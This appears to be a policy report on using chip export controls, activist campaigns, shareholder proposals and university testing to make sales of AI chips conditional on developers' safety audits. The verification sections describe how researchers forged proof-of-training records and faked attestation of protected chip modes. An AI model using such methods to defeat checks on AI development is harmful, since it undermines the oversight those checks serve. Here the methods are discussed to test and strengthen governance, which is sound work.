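Taiwan has its own export controls too. It isn't an official member of the main international export control groups but copies their lists into its own law, and unlike EU countries it can restrict sales to named buyers. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. That September it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office there. It suspended the limits two days later so that the two sides could talk. Taiwan is evidently willing to use chip exports for political ends, at least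 against a country that buys few of its chips.

A Taiwanese government is very unlikely to risk its relationship with the United States by making chip sales to American AI companies conditional on safety tests that Washington has declined to require. Taiwan depends on American weapons and possibly American troops to deter a Chinese invasion, and TSMC earns about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers. Taiwan could probably enforce a condition that Washington wanted, or one so mild that nobody there objected.

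The United States has the widest reach, because many of the chip designers are American and the foreign direct product rule covers foreign companies that use American technology, including ASML. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, notes that ASML develops and builds its light sources in San Diego, and that less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Europe. He concludes that Washington, rather than The Hague, holds the power over ASML.

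| | Netherlands | Taiwan | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main firm or firms | ASML | TSMC | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google |
| Contracts between the firm and a developer | Four or five | Three or four | Two or three, or none for Google's own laboratory |
| Time until a refusal hurts | Several months to a year | Weeks or months | Weeks |
| Can it single out one developer? | Hardly | Partly | Yes, through cloud providers |
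| Main weakness | Pressure from Washington and Beijing | Dependence on American protection | No licence needed for chips used at home |

The United States is therefore the only one of the three that could plausibly impose a safety condition alone and keep it in place. It would still need a new law to apply the condition to chips used in American data centres.

### Could Washington overrule the Dutch?

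On paper, the American and Dutch governments can each veto a sale by ASML. America's foreign direct product rule lets BIS forbid ASML to ship a machine, but it doesn't let BIS order ASML to ship one that the Dutch government has blocked. If the Netherlands refused to license machines for TSMC until TSMC accepted an audit clause, the United States could not lawfully issue the licence instead.

The United States would have many other ways to respond. It could raise tariffs or withhold the light sources from San Diego, though withholding them would also disrupt the supply of American companies' chips. It could also restrict access to AI itself. Casteels recalls that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, which cut Europeans off for nearly three weeks. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for defence. Few Dutch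 cabinets would accept these consequences for a policy that most voters had never heard of.

If the US government were merely indifferent, the Netherlands would have more freedom to set conditions. It could probably impose a narrow, inexpensive one that the leading American developers already met, such as publishing a safety framework, without facing retaliation. The risk of retaliation rises with the condition's cost to American companies, so the Netherlands would be least free to impose the conditions that would most change what developers do.

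Relocation is a slower threat, because ASML relies on thousands of suppliers and on optics from Zeiss in Germany, and would need at least several years to rebuild its Dutch factories elsewhere. If it left the EU, Germany could still require licences for the optics. But ASML could expand abroad without closing anything at home, and the Dutch government takes that possibility seriously. In 2024 it promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, largely to persuade ASML to keep growing there.

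ASML could also redesign its machines to avoid American parts, which would weaken Washington's control. *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis by the policy consultancy Capstone, mentions this as one possible response to the MATCH Act. ASML would have to replace the light source, so this would not quickly make the Dutch independent of the US.

*Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay on how medium-sized countries might influence AI, points out that nobody has tested empirically how far these countries can use a chokepoint to change a leading power's decisions. The ASML record does not settle this, because the Netherlands has mostly used its chokepoint as a leading power wanted.

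### What a small coalition would add

A group of the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would control nearly all advanced lithography, its optics, most high-bandwidth memory and most advanced chip production. The United States or China would find it harder to punish five countries than one. With Taiwan, home of TSMC, as a member, the group could also refuse a particular designer's order instead of threatening a whole factory. But the members would need to check one another's exporters, since CoCom failed when a single government trusted a false description.

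*Chips for Peace* would build such a group around the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November 2025 draft treaty, goes much further and would start with both the United States and China. Those two would run its governing council, and states with "specific leverage over AI development", presumably including the Netherlands and Taiwan, might join them later.

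The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Members would locate existing AI chips, track every new one from the factory and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s, each running at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about five years to reach the banned level but only about 18 days to reach the level that requires approval.

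A small coalition could not enforce those limits in American or Chinese data centres. The draft treaty assumes that both powers must take part, and it estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A coalition that included neither power could still adopt the part about tracking new chips. ASML knows where its machines are, TSMC knows how many AI processors it makes and for whom, and the memory makers know how much high-bandwidth memory they sell. If the five governments required these companies to report to a shared register, they could compare the figures and notice chips missing from one company's records.

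The Netherlands already belongs to a possible forum for this. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). A register would not make any developer safer by itself, but it would cost far less than a refusal to sell. The US government also has its own reason to want one, because it would help catch smugglers.

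## What can non-profits and universities add?

Some non-profits and universities want AI developers to accept outside tests, which most governments have been slow to require. These groups can't block chip shipments, but they can make it harder for a chip firm to ignore the issue.

### How campaigners change a company's conduct

The economist David Baron called this "private politics", meaning attempts by private groups to change a company's practices without going through a legislature or a court. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, describe a campaign as an offer with three parts. The campaigner makes a demand, promises a reward if the company accepts it and threatens harm if it refuses. The reward might be public praise or a seal of approval, and the harm might be bad publicity or trouble recruiting staff. A company that cares only about profit accepts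 when

cost of meeting the demand ≤ reward + harm.

In this model, campaigners ask more of companies that are likely to give in, and threaten them with more harm, because the campaigners will probably not have to carry out the threat. Nvidia is a hard target because few members of the public buy data-centre processors, whereas motorists can punish an oil company by driving to another petrol station.

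Campaigners can still put pressure on such a company through the businesses it deals with. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests. It began with Boise Cascade's customers, which had brands to protect. The copy-shop chain Kinko's quickly agreed to stop buying old-growth products, and the home-improvement chains Home Depot and Lowe's followed. Lowe's agreed before RAN had run any advertisements against it. Boise Cascade then stood to lose part of its market, and it stopped the logging.

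RAN also pressed banks that financed destructive projects. After Citigroup accepted RAN's demands, its chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase and urge them to do the same, because a company is at a disadvantage if it bears a cost that its competitors don't. Nvidia would have the same reason to want any safety condition applied to AMD and Google too.

The threat of a law makes companies more willing to concede. *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014) adds a legislature to the model. In it, a company either restrains itself just enough that legislators can no longer agree on anything stricter, or lobbies them instead. If campaigners get voters in the key legislators' districts to care about the issue, lobbying becomes more expensive and the company restrains itself more.

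Suppose a safety condition would cost Nvidia $500 million a year, and campaigners can offer benefits or threaten losses worth only $60 million. Nvidia would refuse. Now suppose Congress might also pass a law that would cost Nvidia $10 billion, and that accepting the condition would make the law less likely. Counting the campaigners' $60 million, Nvidia should accept if doing so cuts the chance of the law by at least 4.4 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why campaigners may do more by making a law seem likely than by embarrassing the company.

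Companies can also use voluntary concessions to avoid a better law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, and found that modest voluntary programmes by companies could reduce demand for stricter environmental rules. A chip firm could similarly weaken support for compulsory audits by promising to ask each large customer for a safety framework, which the leading developers already publish.

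Studies of real companies broadly support the theory. *Responding to public and private politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) found that large American companies were more likely to agree to disclose their climate strategies and emissions to a group of investors if shareholders had filed environmental resolutions against them or others in their industry, or if they faced the threat of state regulation. Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) found that shareholder pressure increased disclosure of climate risks, especially when it came from large institutional investors.

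Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li studied a large investor that made 2,152 private attempts between 1999 and 2009 to persuade 613 American companies to change their environmental, social or governance practices. Of these attempts, 18 percent succeeded. Over the following year, shares in the companies that agreed did about 7 percentage points better than expected, while shares in the others performed as expected. The study doesn't prove that the investor's pressure raised share values, because the companies that agreed may have been the ones for which the change was already profitable. Most of the demands also cost much less to meet than turning away a customer would.

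### Campaigns about chip sales

The most developed non-profit campaign about chip sales concerns smuggling. The Center for AI Safety is known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supports the Chip Security Act, the bill that would make sellers verify where their chips are. But the fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues for the bill almost entirely in terms of rivalry with China. It cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. It also argues that location checks would let American companies export more, because officials would no longer need to restrict whole regions to stop smuggling.

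That argument appeals to many legislators who have no interest in regulating American AI developers. But some of the evidence for it is out of date. The group puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, but Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds to the industry's objections. Trade associations argued that companies should first validate the tracking technology "at a global deployment scale". They also said that many data centres have no outside network connection and that tracking would make American chips less competitive. Nvidia campaigned against back doors, off-switches and spyware.

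The group has good answers to two of these points. The bill allows on-site audits where a chip can't connect to a network, and nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. But the group overstates its case when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" off-switches. The clause it quotes says only that the bill should not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, so Nvidia could still add one voluntarily.

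Campaigners have promised the industry that chips would report their location but never slow down or stop. That will make it harder for supporters of conditional sales to ask later for chips that stop working without a licence, because opponents will remind them of the promise.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to stop a sale in April 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips for $16 billion. US rules already barred exports of such chips for use in Chinese supercomputers above a performance limit. IFP calculated that the buyers could stay below the limit only by spreading the chips over about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 each, which would make little sense for companies that benefit from large clusters. It argued that the order was therefore a "red flag", which a seller must investigate under BIS's know-your-customer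 guidance. If Nvidia could not find an innocent explanation, it would have to forgo the sale or consult BIS.

Nvidia disclosed soon afterwards that the government had restricted H20 exports. IFP may have had little to do with this, since its paper cited reports that new rules were ready. But its method could be useful again. US export law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so anyone who sends Nvidia solid evidence about a customer makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know. This works only if the law already forbids the sale, and no US law forbids selling chips to a developer that skips its safety tests.

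*Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on creating superintelligent AI, is more directly about AI safety. It lists chokepoints that get less attention than Nvidia and ASML, such as the Japanese companies that dominate photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used to print chips. PauseAI wants governments to press suppliers to make sure nobody uses their products for dangerous training runs. It also wants governments to force chip designers to install firmware that requires owners to get a licence for heavy use. PauseAI addresses these proposals to governments rather than to chip firms.

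Other campaigners focus on AI developers. Max Tegmark, whose organisation ran a 2025 campaign against superintelligence, told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of the major American developers but did not expect them to sign. He hoped to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government "just steps in".

No public campaign appears to have asked a chip firm to refuse to sell to AI developers that fail a safety standard. The closest example is the Dutch newspaper article of July 2026 that proposed such a rule for ASML's machines. So nobody knows how Nvidia would respond to the demand, or whether a few months of publicity would persuade it to adopt a written policy.

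Some non-profits would oppose attaching conditions to chip sales. In a letter quoted on Bailey's digital scholarship blog, anti-monopoly groups complained that Nvidia's dominance lets it set "the terms of trade". Conditions on sales depend on that power, so groups that want to break it up are unlikely to support them.

### Shareholder proposals

Anyone who has held enough Nvidia shares for long enough can ask the company to put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. These votes are usually advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority.

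One investor proposal came fairly close to the idea of conditional sales. PRI's *Customer Due Diligence at NVIDIA CORPORATION*, an entry in the database of a UN-backed investor network, describes investors' request for an independent report on whether Nvidia's checks could detect customers who use its products to violate human rights. The investors cited chips sold to a computing centre in Xinjiang that the Chinese government used to monitor Uyghurs. They withdrew the proposal before a vote. Investors often withdraw proposals after a company makes a promise, but PRI gives no reason in this case.

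Another American chipmaker, Texas Instruments, did face shareholder votes on its customers' conduct. Researchers had found that it and one other company were the original manufacturers of about a quarter of the dual-use parts in 27 Russian weapons systems. Friends Fiduciary, a Quaker investment manager, proposed an independent report on how Texas Instruments checked for misuse of its products. Governance Intelligence reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, refused to let the company leave the proposal off the ballot. It received 19.17 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights and Material Risks Related to the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*. PRI's *Due diligence to trace company produce misuse (Russia-Ukraine Invasion)* records 23.05 percent for a similar proposal.

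At Nvidia's meeting in June 2026, 18 percent of votes supported a request to report emissions from customers' use of its products, according to Green Century's *Shareholders Call for NVIDIA to Report Carbon Costs of AI* (2026). Green Century, the investment firm that filed the request, noted that AMD and Intel already publish such figures. By contrast, PRI's *Simple majority vote at NVIDIA CORPORATION* records 91.12 percent for a proposal to end voting rules that require more than a simple majority. Nvidia's shareholders will evidently vote for outside proposals, at least when these strengthen their own rights.

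| Proposal | Company | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on whether customers violate human rights | Nvidia | Withdrawn |
| Report on emissions from customers' use of products | Nvidia | 18% |
| Report on customers' misuse of chips | Texas Instruments | 19.17% |
| Similar report on misuse | Texas Instruments | 23.05% |
| End voting rules that need more than a simple majority | Nvidia | 91.12% |

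No single shareholder controls Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) told investors in May that Jensen Huang held 3.58 percent of its shares, BlackRock 7.43 percent and Vanguard 7.31 percent. Even together, BlackRock and Vanguard held slightly less than the 15 percent needed to call a special meeting.

A safety proposal would probably fail even if BlackRock and Vanguard supported it. About 16.2 billion shares voted for or against one of the directors at the 2025 meeting, according to Nvidia (2025). BlackRock and Vanguard held about 3.6 billion shares, equal to 22 percent of that total. If both opposed the 2026 emissions proposal, a rough calculation suggests that switching sides would have raised support from 18 to about 40 percent, which is still too little to pass. A proposal to refuse customers would probably get less support, because it would cost Nvidia much more than reporting emissions.

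Investors may also find it harder to get proposals onto the ballot. Companies used to ask SEC staff to confirm that they could omit a proposal without consequences. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) counted 174 excluded proposals in the 2026 season, down from 192, but the share excluded rose because investors had submitted fewer. Investors may now turn to the courts instead, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*.

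ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors, lists two more proposals filed at Nvidia for 2026. In one, investors asked why the company sells to armed forces, and in the other, they asked it to disclose more about its lobbying. Neither was among the four shareholder proposals on the ballot that Boardroom Alpha (2026) describes, perhaps because the investors withdrew them.

Small investors can win concessions without a majority. Green Century got Nvidia to commit to a renewable energy goal in 2023. On AI safety, investors could realistically start by asking Nvidia to report what it knows about its largest customers' safety practices. This would cost the company little and give campaigners something to check later.

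### What else could move Nvidia?

Employees have changed technology companies' policies before. In 2018, after about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military AI project, Google decided not to renew the contract. Nvidia also needs engineers who could easily find other jobs. But many of its employees own shares in the company, so a condition that reduced sales would cost them money, and they have not publicly demanded one.

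Staff may be more useful as sources of information. Nvidia has a hotline where employees, customers and partners can anonymously report breaches of its code of conduct. A 2025 Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines for export violations. The fine for illegally shipping $100 million worth of chips could reach $200 million, and a tenth of that would be a strong incentive to report the shipment. A similar reward could work for a safety rule, because an AI developer's employees would know whether it had skipped a test.

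Nvidia's large customers are unlikely to ask it for a rule that would bind them too. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon have public brands, which makes them easier targets for campaigners than Nvidia, and all three rent out computing power. If campaigners persuaded them to require their largest tenants to undergo audits, they wouldn't need Nvidia's cooperation. Some of these companies partly own developers that would be audited, so campaigners would also need to insist on independent auditors.

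Lawsuits could pressure Nvidia's directors. Delaware law, which governs the company, lets shareholders sue directors who ignore clear signs that their company is breaking the law. Boeing's directors settled such a case in 2021 for $237.5 million after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued Texas Instruments, AMD and Intel in Texas, alleging that the companies had failed to keep their chips out of Russian weapons. But courts have been reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for everything its customers do, and a developer that skips a voluntary safety test hasn't broken any law.

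Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist rules on models. In July 2026 it led a group of technology companies that called for more American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fortune (2026) noted that such models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. A safety condition that discouraged developers from releasing their weights would cost Nvidia some of those sales.

Exposing broken promises is probably the best method available to non-profits. It is cheap, needs no shareholder vote and has worked on other suppliers, as when Mastercard cut off Pornhub days after a newspaper column. But Nvidia has made no promises about its customers' safety practices, so campaigners would first need a written policy or a law. They could then look for sales that violated it.

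### Building and breaking verification technology

Universities can help find out whether a safety condition is enforceable. In 2021, a team led by University of Toronto researchers proposed that a checker replay parts of a training run from saved copies of the model. They hoped that faking those copies would take at least as much work as honest training.

Other academics soon found ways to produce false records that passed the check, using little computation. Some of the original researchers later co-wrote a paper describing further weaknesses. A chip firm or government that had put the first version into its contracts would have relied on a test that a dishonest developer could beat.

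University researchers have also attacked the hardware. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company described a device, built for under $1,000, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, and showed that an attacker could then forge evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. Intel and AMD replied that their protections do not cover such physical attacks. That may be acceptable for a bank that rents servers from a trusted cloud provider, but it is a bigger problem for a seller checking on a reluctant developer, whose own staff might be able to open the servers.

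Chip firms test their own products too, but they have reasons to keep embarrassing results quiet, while academics can advance their careers by publishing them. A safety law could therefore give university teams access to verification hardware before it becomes compulsory, and let them publish any flaws they find once the manufacturer has had time to fix them.

### Judging whether a developer complies

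Since 1920, the University of Nebraska has run the tests that a state law made a condition of selling tractors. The law, passed in 1919, barred companies from selling a new tractor model in Nebraska until the university's engineers had tested it. One of the legislators behind it was a farmer who had bought tractors that performed much worse than advertised. The university measured pulling power and fuel use and published the results, so farmers no longer had to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

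The tractor law had two advantages that an AI rule would lack. Engineers agreed on how to measure pulling power, but researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. The university could also test the machine farmers would buy, whereas an AI developer may change its model every week.

Universities already compare AI developers in less demanding ways. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers began with colleagues elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, though the researchers changed some of the criteria. The index shows that academics are willing to give powerful companies poor marks. It measures disclosure rather than safety, and a low score does not limit a company's access to chips.

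A chip seller could start by asking a university to judge something narrow, such as whether a developer had run the tests in its own safety framework. The university would need access to the developer's internal records, and it would need staff with security clearance for the most dangerous subjects. It would also have to exclude researchers who consult for the developer or hope to work there, which could be difficult because most leading companies in the field recruit from the same departments.

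### Universities as buyers and research partners

American universities have shown that they can impose conditions on a supply chain when a company wants something they own. Many license their names and logos to clothing companies on condition that factories respect workers' rights. In 2009, Russell Athletic closed a factory in Honduras after its workers formed a union. An independent monitor supported by the universities investigated, and around 100 universities ended or suspended Russell's licences. In November, Russell agreed to open a new factory and rehire 1,200 workers. The condition passed from the universities through a clothing company to a factory abroad, much as it would under a flow-down clause.

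Universities have far less power as buyers of chips. Princeton announced in 2024 that it was buying 300 H100s, a large order for a university. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped that much computing power about every 13 minutes. If 100 universities each bought 1,000 accelerators at $30,000, they would spend $3 billion, or about 3 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter. They could reasonably ask for a safety report in return, but Nvidia wouldn't refuse to sell to OpenAI to keep their business.

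Non-profits and universities are harder to replace as research partners. ASML set up the Advanced Research Center for Nanolithography in Amsterdam with two local universities and the Dutch research council. The center studies the physics behind chipmaking machines, including the tin plasma that produces extreme ultraviolet light. Ian Buck, who created Nvidia's CUDA software, had earlier developed a forerunner called Brook at Stanford.

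A university could use its next research contract to ask a chip firm for a safety policy, or for access to hardware that outsiders want to test, though it can't take back research it has already published. One precedent for ending a partnership over a company's conduct dates from 2019, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stopped accepting new projects from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, citing federal investigations into alleged sanctions violations. But the US government was already pressing both companies. A university that challenged ASML or Nvidia without such support would risk losing the funding to another university.

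### Evidence that governments can agree on

Governments that distrust each other may still accept measurements from scientists. In 1986 the American non-profit Natural Resources Defense Council made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor nuclear test sites. The Reagan administration was then arguing that nobody could reliably verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Within months, seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, and other American institutions installed instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Their work showed that outsiders could monitor the area from inside the country, and it improved estimates of how well distant instruments would detect small explosions. The project didn't produce a test ban by itself, and it depended on Soviet permission.

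For AI, the closest equivalent is the *International AI Safety Report*, first published in 2025. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal led about 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 30 countries and several international organisations. The report gives governments a shared account of the risks, but it is based on published research, not inspections of chips or developers. A similar group could compare chip production figures with the number of chips in known data centres, if companies had to provide the data.

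Universities can also bring companies and officials together. In early 2025, Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues held a two-day workshop on the chip industry with experts from universities, companies and government, which they describe in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026). The participants proposed standard emissions labels and worried that secrecy in the supply chain hides harm to workers and the environment. The workshop wasn't about safety conditions, but the paper illustrates the obstacles that outside researchers would face. It cites a study of chip workplaces in which 33 percent of chemical products contained at least one secret ingredient. Companies that withhold such information from health researchers are unlikely to hand over their customer records unless a law requires it.

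### Dependence on chip firms

Many of the academics best qualified to examine chip firms need those firms' products and money. Jensen Huang's family foundation has donated $108.3 million worth of computing time to universities and other non-profit research institutes, and Nvidia plans to give some recipients free engineering help. In 2020 Nvidia and its co-founder Chris Malachowsky each gave the University of Florida about $25 million for AI; Nvidia's share came as hardware, software and training. Even the US government's National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme to give academics more computing power, began with a $30 million contribution from Nvidia.

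These gifts support useful research, and nobody has shown that Nvidia has used them to suppress criticism. But a laboratory that expects its next batch of chips from Nvidia has a reason to avoid research that might criticize the company. The risk is greatest for a university that judges whether Nvidia has enforced a safety condition. It is lower for one that only tests AI developers, although Nvidia has invested in several of them.

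Universities also depend on governments. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard during a dispute over how the university was run. A government that disliked a safety finding could make a similar threat. It would be safer to spread the testing across several universities in different countries and pay for it from a fund that neither chip firms nor developers control. The testers would also need computing power from more than one supplier.

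### Combining the three

Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows how governments, non-profits and universities can together achieve what none of them would have managed alone. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' exhaust on the road rather than in the laboratory. In 2014 the engineers reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed and a second emitted 5 to 20 times as much, while a BMW mostly met the standard.

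The non-profit had asked the question and the university had produced the evidence, but Volkswagen responded to the results by blaming technical problems and recalling almost 500,000 cars for a repair that did not fix them. It admitted that its software cheated on laboratory tests only in September 2015, after American regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models, which it could not sell without approval.

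Governments, universities and non-profits could divide the work of a safety condition on chip sales in the same way. A law would forbid chip firms from supplying large developers that lack a valid certificate. Universities would develop the tests, try to defeat them and recheck a sample of the certifiers' work. Non-profits would watch for expired certificates, collect reports from whistleblowers and publicise any sales that broke the law. They would also watch the regulator, which might be reluctant to act against a company as valuable as Nvidia.

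The engineers in West Virginia could test Volkswagen's cars without asking the company, because anybody can buy or borrow a car. Academics can likewise test AI models that are already on the market. But they can't test a model that a developer keeps for internal use, or see how it was trained, unless the developer agrees. The law would therefore have to give academics access, and make refusal grounds for a developer to lose its certificate.
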